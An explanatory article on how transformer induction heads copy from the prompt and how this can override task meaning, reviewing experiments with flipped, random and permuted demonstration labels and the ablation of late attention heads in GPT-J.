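# When copying from the prompt overrides the meaning of the task in language models

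## How a transformer copies from its own context

Large language models produce text by predicting what comes next, and earlier text is often a good clue because names, phrases and patterns such as question-and-answer lists tend to repeat. During training, models therefore learn internal mechanisms that find earlier text in the prompt and raise the probability of repeating it. These mechanisms usually help. They let a model keep using a name it never saw in training, and they are one candidate explanation for in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt improve a model's performance on a task without changing its weights.

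The same copying mechanism can also cause errors. A model that would otherwise classify a carrot correctly may call it a sport after a few examples with wrong labels. It may also favour a word only because it appeared in an irrelevant sentence, or repeat one phrase endlessly. Researchers have traced several of these failures to particular components and tested whether removing those components restores the right answer. It is still unclear how far a single mechanism explains all of the failures.

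### Tokens, heads and scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for coming next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The relative probabilities of two tokens therefore depend only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

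A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers to produce logits. Each position in the text has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as a representation of the token at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of the transformer around this vector. Every component reads from the vector and adds its output back in, so the final vector is the sum of the starting representation and all the components' outputs. The logits are a linear function of that final vector if we ignore, as the paper does, a normalisation step that rescales it. Each token's logit is therefore also a sum, and we can calculate how much each component contributed to it directly.

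The components are neuron layers, which work on one position at a time, and attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, with the weights adding up to 1. It takes the weighted average of what it reads there and writes a transformed version into the current position's residual stream. One set of the head's parameters determines where it attends, and another determines how the attended token affects the output. In a copying head, attending to a token raises the logit of that same token. Such heads are common. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree by their measure.

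### The induction circuit

A one-layer model copies crudely. A head can attend to earlier tokens that would plausibly follow the current one, based on the training text, and raise their logits. It cannot use what followed the current token the last time it appeared in the context, because the attention weight on an earlier position depends only on the contents of that position and the current one, and in the first layer a position contains no information about its neighbours.

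A second layer removes the obstacle. The two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues had attention heads but no neuron layers. When token A appeared earlier, immediately followed by B, and A has just appeared again ([A][B] … [A]), these models use three steps to predict that B will come next.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one step back from every position. At B's position it attends to A and writes information about A into the residual stream there. That position now carries the identity of B together with a mark that A came before it.
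2. In the second layer, at the second A, an induction head compares the current token with the marks at all earlier positions. The mark at B matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the current position, in a form that raises B's logit.

When there is no match, an induction head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing. The procedure works for any tokens A and B. Elhage and colleagues ran their model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

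*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a follow-up by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues from the same company, Anthropic, has become the standard reference on these heads. It includes a comment from Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, whose team tested the circuit in two-layer models by replacing each head's attention pattern with an idealised one. They compared the resulting loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) with the loss from deleting the head. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The three-step account therefore explains most of what an induction head does in a very small model, but leaves about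 a quarter unexplained.

Other models produce the same behaviour with a different mechanism. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a circuit in which an earlier head finds the previous A and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. Identifying such mechanisms from the weights is impractical in large models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit.

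The usual induction score measures only the attention. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give it for a sequence of N tokens followed by the same N tokens again. Writing a(i, j) for the attention weight from position i to position j, the score is

I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), with the sum running from i = N + 1 to i = 2N − 1.

The token at position i in the second copy first appeared at position i − N, so the token that followed it is at position i − N + 1. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. Bajaj and colleagues set N to 1,000, while Olsson and colleagues, whose version is called the prefix-matching score, repeated 25 random tokens four times, so scores from different papers are only loosely comparable. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, since Bajaj and colleagues found that most heads within a model had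 similar scores.

A high prefix-matching score also doesn't show what the head does with the token it attends to. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on a copying test that runs from −1 to 1. Olsson and colleagues found that it helped with translation. Given an English sentence and the start of its French version, the head attended to the English word to be translated next and generally raised the score of its French equivalent.

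### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers, which is much broader than copying names. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th token of a text and the 50th, because a model that uses context well should predict late tokens better than early ones. In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and an advantage of 0.4 nats means that the 500th token gets, on a geometric average, about one and a half times the probability of the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, gained little of this advantage.

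Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so the argument depends mainly on interventions in small models. In models of up to six layers, Olsson and colleagues deleted attention heads one at a time and measured the loss again. In models with only attention heads, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. In models that also had neuron layers, deleting induction heads still did clear damage, but they treated this as only suggestive evidence about the majority of in-context learning, because heads and neuron layers interact and the damage from separate deletions can't simply be added up.

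Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In a "smeared key" model, the information that attention heads use to recognise a position also includes information from the position before it, in a proportion learned during training. A single layer can then find a position by matching the token before it. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the induction mechanism is enough to produce the jump in in-context learning in small models. As Olsson and colleagues said, it does not rule out other mechanisms in larger models.

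"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. For these models, the evidence is that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, as seen in only 14 or 15 snapshots of each training run, along with a few examples of what individual heads do. The most serious rival explanation the paper names is that models may first learn to combine heads across layers during this period, which would produce induction heads and several other useful circuits at once. The paper rates the case that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium" and correlational. It also measures in-context learning by loss on late tokens, which differs from accuracy on a task with worked examples, and later studies have questioned the link to induction heads for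 such tasks.

One example from the large models bears directly on wrong labels. Olsson and colleagues made up a list in which each line held two words and a number for the pair's category: a month and an animal got 0, a month and a fruit got 1, a colour and an animal got 2, and a colour and a fruit got 3. One head, which also passed the strict test on random tokens, placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category as the current line, even where the words differed. This is a looser form of induction, in which something *like* A came earlier and the head promotes what followed it. The match does not depend on whether the earlier label was correct.

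### Reading a prediction early, and removing a head

The logit lens is one of two methods that recur throughout the research on copying failures. It applies the model's final decoding step to the residual stream at a middle layer. The output is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Repeating this at every layer shows the depth at which a copied word becomes more probable than the right one.

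The method assumes that middle layers represent tokens the same way the last layer does, which is not always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of openly available models, and proposes a corrected version. A right answer that the lens does not show at some layer may still be present there in another form. The lens also only observes the model, so finding out what a head causes requires intervening on the head.

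Researchers usually interfere with a head by ablating it. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts. The two methods can give different results because part of a head's output may be nearly the same on every text, and later layers may depend on that constant part. Zero ablation removes it along with everything else, so performance can drop for reasons unrelated to the prompt being studied. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes what varies between texts, but the result then depends on which texts were averaged.

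Papers use these names differently. Bajaj and colleagues intervened one step earlier, on the attention scores, which they set to minus infinity for zero ablation and to their mean for mean ablation. Olsson and colleagues zeroed the head's output but, in their main results, fixed every head's attention pattern to the one from an intact run. Their deletions therefore changed what later heads carried but not where those heads attended.

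Redundancy also makes it hard to tell what a single head does. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to label an image, given a prompt with two other labelled images. The right answer was always the label of the matching image. Several second-layer heads became induction heads. Deleting the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and deleting any other one had almost no effect. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy with all the other second-layer heads off, but the weaker heads could together make up for its loss. A lack of change after deleting one head is therefore poor evidence that the head does nothing, and studies of copying failures mostly delete heads in groups.

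### Pull and override

Copying heads and the components that process the meaning of a prompt write into the same residual stream. Their contributions to rival tokens add up, and the token with the larger total wins. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, derived this for an idealised two-layer transformer. If the current token is q, and a token v followed q once earlier in the prompt, the logit of v is

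logit(v) = (attention that the induction head gives to v) + log π(v | q),

where π(v | q) is the probability that v follows q in the training data. The attention term cannot exceed 1. The second term has a far wider range: it is −2.3 for a token that follows q one time in ten, and −6.9 for one that follows it one time in a thousand. Wang and Sato noted that an induction head of this strength would seldom get its token chosen, and they went on to consider a version with a stronger head. In the basic version copying takes place, and usually loses.

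Suppose a prompt pairs several vegetables with the label "sport" and then asks for the label of "cabbage". Components that process meaning give "vegetable" 4 logits, copying heads give "sport" 5, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The probability of "sport" is then e⁵/(e⁴ + e⁵), or 73%. Halving the copying contribution to 2.5 lowers the probability to 18%.

| Copying heads' contribution to "sport" (invented) | Probability of "sport" | More probable answer |
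|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | vegetable |
| 2.5 | 18% | vegetable |
| 4 | 50% | tie |
| 5 | 73% | sport |

When the copying heads add 2.5 logits to the wrong label, they make it about ten times as probable as it would otherwise be, but the model still answers correctly. This is a *pull*, meaning that the earlier text raises the score of a token it contains. An *override* is a pull large enough to make the model output the copied token when it would otherwise have answered correctly. A shift in logits or probabilities is enough to establish a pull. Establishing an override also requires evidence that the wrong token scored highest and that the same model answers correctly when the misleading text, or the copying, is removed.

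Measurements often show that copying pulls a model toward the wrong token, but not that it replaced a correct first choice. Olsson and colleagues tracked their models' predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" and then, for the first time, by "Potter". As induction heads formed, predictions of repeated phrases improved, but the loss on this "Potter" rose because the models now gave more probability to "Dursley". The higher loss shows that copying pulled the models away from "Potter", but not that "Potter" had been their first choice before.

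Bajaj and colleagues more cleanly isolated a tendency to copy. They gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list and averaged the next-word probabilities over 5,000 shuffles. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the word that had followed the repeated one had an average probability of 4.3% with one induction head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed. Across the models, removing 100 random heads tended to raise this probability instead, which ties the copying to the induction heads. But a shuffled list has no correct continuation, so the experiment could not test whether copying overrides the meaning of a task.

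Whether copying changes the answer depends on both the size of its contribution and how strongly the meaning of the task favors a different answer. In the invented example, copying adds 5 logits to "sport" and meaning adds 4 to the right answer, so the model favors "sport". If meaning added 7, the probability of "sport" would be only 12%. The same heads can therefore be harmless on a question that the model finds easy and decisive on a harder one. An ablation can also restore the right answer while leaving most of the copying in place, because it only has to reduce the copying contribution from 5 logits to just below 4. If a program samples the next token in proportion to the probabilities, as chat systems commonly do, even a copying contribution of 2.5 logits against 4 would produce "sport" nearly one time in five.

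## How far models follow wrong labels in a prompt

Classification is the simplest task for studying whether a model copies from the prompt or follows the meaning of the task, because an experimenter can change the labels of the worked examples, or demonstrations, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. The best-known experiments seem to contradict one another. One found that wrong labels hardly matter, another that large models follow them, and a third that small models cannot. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers changed the labels and scored the answers.

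### Random, flipped and unrelated labels

A film review that reads "A gorgeous, moving story" would usually get the label "positive". With *random labels*, the experimenter picks each label by chance, so this review may get either "positive" or "negative". With *flipped labels*, the experimenter swaps the two labels throughout, so this review gets "negative" and a scathing one gets "positive". With *semantically unrelated labels*, the experimenter replaces the usual labels with arbitrary words, such as "bar" for every favourable review and "foo" for every unfavourable one.

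These changes create different conflicts. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) separates demonstrations that contradict what a model learned in training from demonstrations that contradict each other. Flipped labels contradict the training but agree with each other, so they define a rule that a model could learn. Random labels contradict both the training and each other, and define no rule. Unrelated labels contradict neither, and test whether a model can learn a new mapping.

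### The early results

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They concluded that the demonstrations mainly convey the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, while the model can already match inputs to labels. When they used random English words as labels, models that had to produce the label lost another 5 to 16 points.

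This result is weaker evidence against copying than it looks. The paper counts 12 models because it used each of the six in two ways. In the ordinary way, the model scores each label given the input. In the other, it scores the input given each label, so it cannot output a copied label in place of the right one. Three of the models used in the ordinary way were also no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much there. Some losses were also larger than the averages, such as nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news.

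In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped between 0 and 100% of the labels in prompts for six two-class tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that perfectly followed the flipped rule would get 0% when all the labels were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and the lowest score among Google's PaLM models was 31%. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than chance, so the paper classed them all as "small".

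When accuracy falls to 50% under flipped labels, the demonstrations have cancelled the labels' ordinary meanings without replacing them. A model that kept those meanings would score as well as before, so the usual summary, that large models follow flipped labels and small ones keep the ordinary meanings, is too simple. Small models also had trouble with new mappings in general. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, which have no competing meaning in the task, they lost more accuracy than large models did. Their failure to flip is therefore partly a failure to learn from demonstrations.

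Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, improved the smallest PaLM model by 9.6 points on unrelated labels. But none of the tuned PaLM models scored below chance on flipped labels, as a model that followed them would. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary symbols in place of labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training included none.

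### A rate that cannot rise above zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, extended the flipped-label test to eight openly available models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, using eight tasks and 1, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations. The paper's main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero in every condition. Krishna Kumar concluded that demonstrations cannot change the meaning of labels for models of this size.

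The measure does not support that conclusion. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, y(x) for the true label, and φ for the function that turns a true label into its flipped version. The rate is then

P( f(x) = y(x) and f(x) = φ(y(x)) ).

The rate counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, because φ changes every label, so a model would score zero whether it applied the flipped rule perfectly or ignored it. The paper's introduction describes the rate as correctness under the flipped meanings, but the paper measures that separately, and the results were far from zero. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.6% on this separate measure on SST-2, a set of short film reviews.

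The accuracies are more informative. On SST-2, scored against the original labels, they were as follows.

| Model | 1 flipped example | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 90.7% |
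| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 93.1% |

With eight flipped examples, the most the experiment tested, the base Llama model gave the flipped label 62.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell 29 points between four and eight examples. Eight examples are evidently too few to make these models flip reliably, but the data don't show that the models cannot flip.

### Tests on newer models

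Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested four sizes of the Qwen3 base model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with 12 demonstrations on simple distinctions such as animals against food. They measured a margin, the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations call for minus that of the other label. With ordinary labels, the demonstrations and the meanings of the words favour the same answer, and with flipped labels they oppose each other. If R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows the meanings, then

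ordinary margin = R + P and flipped margin = R − P.

R is half the sum of the two margins and P is half their difference, so the flipped margin is R − P. In the smallest model, R and P were both about 1.1 nats, and the flipped margin was −0.03. In the 8-billion-parameter model, R was 3.90 and P was 2.85, giving a flipped margin of 1.05 nats, which makes the flipped label nearly three times as probable as the usual one. Larger models thus favored the usual meanings more strongly but still followed the flipped labels more, because R grew more than P. In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning multiplied both R and P by about 2.5 and hardly changed their ratio, so the tuned PaLM models' tendency not to follow flipped labels may not be a general result of instruction tuning.

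Labels that are all the same have a much stronger effect than random ones. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on prompts with eight demonstrations that shared one label, followed by an input from the other class. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model, compared with 51 to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B got none right, but its accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were the same.

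*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes prompts in which every demonstration has the same answer but the test question has a different one. OLMo3-7B showed a strong tendency to repeat the shared answer, while OLMo3-32B more often did the task, though not reliably. Together with the flipped-label results, this suggests that larger models are better at learning the rule behind a set of demonstrations and less prone to repeating their answers.

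### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | Demonstrations | Change to the labels | Score for obeying the demonstrations perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 16 | random | none, as there is no rule |
| Wei and colleagues | 32 | up to 100% flipped | 0% accuracy |
| Krishna Kumar | 1 to 8 | all flipped | 0% accuracy, 0% override rate |
| Gao and Gao | 12 | all flipped | a positive margin |
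| Liu | 8 | all the same | 0% accuracy |

A simple calculation shows how the type of label noise and the number of examples can produce both of the early results. Suppose a reader thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the author of a prompt has reversed the labels, and expects one label in ten to be a slip. A flipped label is then nine times as likely under the reversed rule as under the usual one, and a normal label is nine times less likely. The odds in favour of the reversed rule are

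(1/999) × 9^(flipped labels − normal labels).

After three flipped examples and no normal ones, the probability of the reversed rule is 42%, and after four it is 87%. With random labels, the numbers of flipped and normal examples are about equal, so the odds of the reversed rule stay near 1 in 1,000. The same reader would therefore ignore random labels, as in the experiments of Min and colleagues, and follow flipped ones, as text-davinci-002 mostly did.

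Real models need more examples than this invented reader. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fitted a belief-updating model to flipped sentiment labels, and its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the probabilities that a language model gave to the flipped label. The language model needed substantially more examples to flip labels than to adopt a persona. The log-odds of the wrong answer also rise with the number of examples if each wrong label adds a little to the total contribution of the copying heads, so the good fit does not show that the language model was making an inference.

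The PaLM and Qwen3 results indicate that size matters within a family, but no fixed number of parameters separates models that follow flipped labels from those that don't. Qwen3-8B leaned towards flipped labels with 12 examples, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 only reached chance level with 32. The comparison is not direct, because the tasks were different and probably easier for Qwen3, but it casts doubt on the general claim that small models cannot follow flipped labels. None of these flipped-label tests from 2025 and 2026 used a model above 12 billion parameters.

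### When following wrong labels is an error

Researchers have described following flipped labels as both a strength and a weakness. Wei and colleagues called it an ability that emerges with scale. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same trend with 16 demonstrations but described larger models as more easily affected by noise. Whether the behaviour is a strength or a weakness depends on what the prompt's writer wants.

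A repair firm might file customer reviews as "positive" when they confirm a fault. If it gives a model 20 consistent examples and no other instruction, the right label for a scathing review that confirms a fault is "positive", but scoring against the original labels would count that answer as a mistake. Following the labels is an error when the prompt fixes the usual meanings and the examples contain slips, when the labels are noise, or when the examples are all correct but happen to come from one class. It is unclear whether it is an error in Krishna Kumar's prompts, which asked the model to classify a review as POS or NEG in the ordinary way, then showed reversed labels. A model that kept the usual meanings may have been sensibly following the instruction.

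Liu's results are also open to both readings. As Liu acknowledged, eight identical labels are good evidence for the rule "always give this answer". Liu's stronger argument uses demonstrations with varied nonsense labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer, "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with inference because varied nonsense should be uninformative. But such labels do show what vocabulary the prompt's author wants, even if they leave open which word is right, so a person filling in the next line would probably avoid "dog" too.

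Changing the instruction while keeping the examples the same would help to separate the two readings. A model that infers the author's intention should reverse its answers when told that the labels are reversed, and answer normally when told that some are mistaken. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses a related design that pairs the same input with a standard and a non-standard instruction. A model that succeeds only with the standard instruction understands the input but does the standard task even when instructed otherwise.

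Explicit instructions can change how a moderately sized model interprets words. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for 870 ordered word pairs. The average probability of the substitute word in a fitting sentence rose from 0 to 59%, and that of the ordinary word fell from 18% to 2%. A single later sentence that used the words in a contrary way reversed the preference, although such sentences had almost no effect without the instruction. The preference apparently depended on the relative influence of the instruction and the usage.

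Camassa and Shiller (2026) report the clearest errors by models in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. They instructed 13 models to give a fixed answer to every question, such as "USA", and then inserted up to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant had answered "EU". On tests of this kind, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 49%. Some answers from Hermes-4 70B were errors even if a user who lets 50 wrong answers pass has arguably accepted them, because the model worked through the conflict correctly in its written reasoning and then output the pattern anyway. Allowing reasoning before the answer helped overall, raising GPT-5.2 from 17% to 64%.

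Tasks with more than two labels offer another test, because a model can stop following the usual rule without following the new one. For news topics, Krishna Kumar shifted each of four labels one place along a cycle. With eight examples, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the usual label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8%, which is less than the 25% expected from guessing. The remaining 35% fitted neither rule. The examples had disrupted the old mapping without teaching the new one, which is hard to describe as correct inference. A stricter test would leave one class out of the examples, so that its shifted label appears in none of them and the model could not get the right answer by copying.

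The same ambiguity affects experiments that remove attention heads. If a model scores higher on the original labels after losing some heads, it may have stopped making a copying error, or it may have become worse at learning the rule that the demonstrations define. Accuracy on flipped labels alone cannot distinguish these outcomes, so researchers also need to test whether the model can still learn to use labels with no prior meaning for the task, such as "foo" and "bar".

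## The attention heads that copy wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, made the best-known attempt to find which components make a model follow wrong labels. They suspected that a model often reaches the right answer partway through its layers, then replaces it with one that matches the demonstrations. They tested for this in 11 models of 410 million to 20 billion parameters, and studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, in the most detail. In GPT-J, they traced part of the effect to five attention heads, about 1% of the total.

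### Labels shifted along a cycle

Each prompt held up to 40 demonstrations from one of 14 text-classification datasets, which covered subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics. In prompts with wrong labels, each class took the label of the next class in a cycle. For example, all business stories might be labelled "Sci/Tech", science stories "World", world news "Sports" and sports stories "Business". Halawi and colleagues call these permuted labels. With only two classes, they are the same as flipped labels.

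The score was a *calibrated accuracy* measured against the original labels, because a model may favour one label whatever the input. In a two-class task, an answer counts as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. For example, if a model's median probability for "positive" is 70%, a review that gets 60% counts as "negative", although the model would output "positive". Calibration makes the results less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but a calibrated error is not necessarily a wrong output, so these figures are slightly indirect evidence of an override.

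With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy averaged 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted ones, a gap of 28 points. Guessing could cause a drop that large, so Halawi and colleagues counted how often GPT-J chose the exact label that the permutation assigned to the input, using the nine datasets with more than two classes. This *permuted score* doubled between 0 and 40 demonstrations, which means that many of the errors matched the permuted labeling in the demonstrations.

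GPT-J also lost 12 points when only half of the labels were permuted and 15 points when all of them were random. The 15-point loss is far larger than the average of 2.6 points that Min and colleagues found for random labels in classification. This may be partly because they used 16 demonstrations, and the loss tends to grow with the number of demonstrations. Random labels would have little effect on a model that was only inferring a rule, so the loss fits copying better than inference, although random labels could also reduce a model's confidence that the labels carry their usual meaning.

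### The layer where the answers diverge

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to see where in the network the wrong labels took effect. They calculated the accuracy of the lens's early predictions at every layer, both for prompts with correct labels and for prompts with permuted ones.

In the early layers, the two kinds of prompt gave similar accuracy. Deeper in the model, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but began to fall with permuted ones. Halawi and colleagues define the *critical layer* as the layer at which the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it fell between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, it fell between layers 13 and 17. They call the later decline *overthinking* because stopping early would have given a better answer. The prediction after 16 layers of GPT-J was more accurate than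 the full model's on all but one dataset, and in Llama-2-7B the prediction after 19 layers was more accurate on all 14.

The effect depends somewhat on the prompt. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 wordings of the same film-review task, and accuracy with wrong labels rose and then fell in 10 of them. The tuned lens, the corrected version of the logit lens, also showed overthinking when its developers applied it to this setting.

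To find out which components cause the decline, Halawi and colleagues set the attention heads, the neuron layers or both to zero after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The gaps below are the average accuracy with correct labels minus the average with permuted labels, in percentage points.

| Model | Nothing removed | Late heads removed | Late neuron layers removed | Both removed |
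|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 12.2 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 28.1 | 16.9 | 27.9 | 16.3 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 16.5 | 16.4 | 12.0 | 16.1 |

In GPT-J, the late heads account for about 11 of the 28 points and the late neuron layers for almost none. Nearly all of the improvement from removing the late heads came from higher accuracy under permuted labels, as accuracy with correct labels fell by only a point. On DBPedia, where the model must say which of 14 kinds of thing an article describes, accuracy under permuted labels rose from 56.0% to 83.5%. This is about as strong a sign of an override as calibrated scores can give, because the model had what it needed to classify these articles and its late heads made more than a quarter of the answers wrong. On SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing the late heads brought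 no improvement.

GPT-NeoX does not fit the pattern. Removing its late heads left the gap at 16.4 points. Removing its late neuron layers seems to have narrowed the gap, but mostly by damaging the model. Accuracy on DBPedia with correct labels fell from 90.4% to zero, which more than explains the fall in the average. The cut may have started at too late a layer in this model, since the critical layers in its instruction-tuned version were between 10 and 13. Even so, the evidence that late attention heads cause overthinking comes mainly from GPT-J.

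### How to recognise a false induction head

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copy wrong labels from similar earlier examples. They called this relative of the induction head a *false induction head*. To qualify, a head had to attend to labels, prefer the labels of examples in the same class as the current input, and raise the probability of the labels it attended to.

A prefix-matching score covers the first two properties. It differs from the score for ordinary induction heads, which requires the same token to occur twice. Here the earlier input only has to belong to the same class. For a head h and a current input x,

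PM(h) = Σ a(x, yᵢ) over demonstrations of the same class as x − 1/(L − 1) × Σ a(x, yᵢ) over all other demonstrations,

where a(x, yᵢ) is the attention that the head pays, when the model is about to label x, to the label of demonstration i, and L is the number of different labels.

The researchers calculated the score on a toy dataset called Unnatural, in which the model sorts words into "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal". Suppose the prompt labels every vegetable "sport" and the current input is "beet". The first sum is the attention on the word "sport" after onions, carrots and other vegetables. The second is the attention on the labels that follow animals and sports, divided by two because there are two other classes. A head with 60% of its attention on the vegetables' labels, 10% on the animals' labels and 10% on the sports' labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads its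 attention evenly over all the labels scores zero, because its attention doesn't depend on the class. A head that attends to the word "onions" but not to the label after it also scores zero.

Like the category-matching head that Olsson and colleagues described, this formula does not depend on whether the labels are wrong. The word "false" therefore describes the prompts in which these heads were found more than the heads themselves. Halawi and colleagues suggested that the heads are in late layers because they attend to complex features, such as whether an example is correct, that earlier layers have not yet computed. But the model also has to compute an example's class before the heads can use it, so their late position would make sense even if they had no information about correctness.

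*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same operation without reference to errors. In its account, induction heads find the labels whose stored representations resemble the current input and copy information from those labels to the end of the prompt.

### Removing five heads

Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer in all three models the researchers plotted. To test whether such heads cause the errors, they set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero and ran the model on all 14 datasets. They had chosen these heads using only the toy dataset, so any improvement on the other datasets would show that the heads behave similarly across tasks.

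The gap between correct and permuted labels shrank by an average of 38.9% according to the paper's introduction, or 38.4% according to its results. Accuracy with correct labels fell by 1.3 points. In a control that removed five random heads, the individual results average to a reduction of about 4%. The effect varied a great deal between datasets.

| Dataset | Gap before removal (points) | Reduction, five chosen heads | Reduction, five random heads |
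|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 53.1 | 55% | −8% |
| Ethos (hate speech) | 40.2 | 21% | 6% |
| SICK (inference) | 36.6 | 15% | −3% |
| DBPedia (topics) | 35.5 | 22% | −1% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 8.2 | 62% | 23% |
| RTE (inference) | 6.2 | 95% | 5% |

The average of these percentages slightly overstates the result, because some of the largest percentages come from the smallest gaps. The 95% reduction on RTE is 5.9 points, while the 22% reduction on DBPedia is 7.8 points. If we weight each dataset by the size of its gap, the reduction is about a third, or 9 of the 28 points. Removing every attention head after layer 16 recovered only 11 points, so removing the five heads recovered most of what removing all the late heads did. More than half of the gap has some other cause.

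Removing the heads helped less when only half of the labels were wrong, which is closer to the mistakes people make in practice. In that setting, the gap shrank by 15% on average but widened on five of the 14 datasets. On Ethos, removing the heads did not help with half-permuted or random labels. This is roughly what we should expect from heads that match by class, because when half of the labels are right, the heads promote right labels as well as wrong ones, and removing them stops both.

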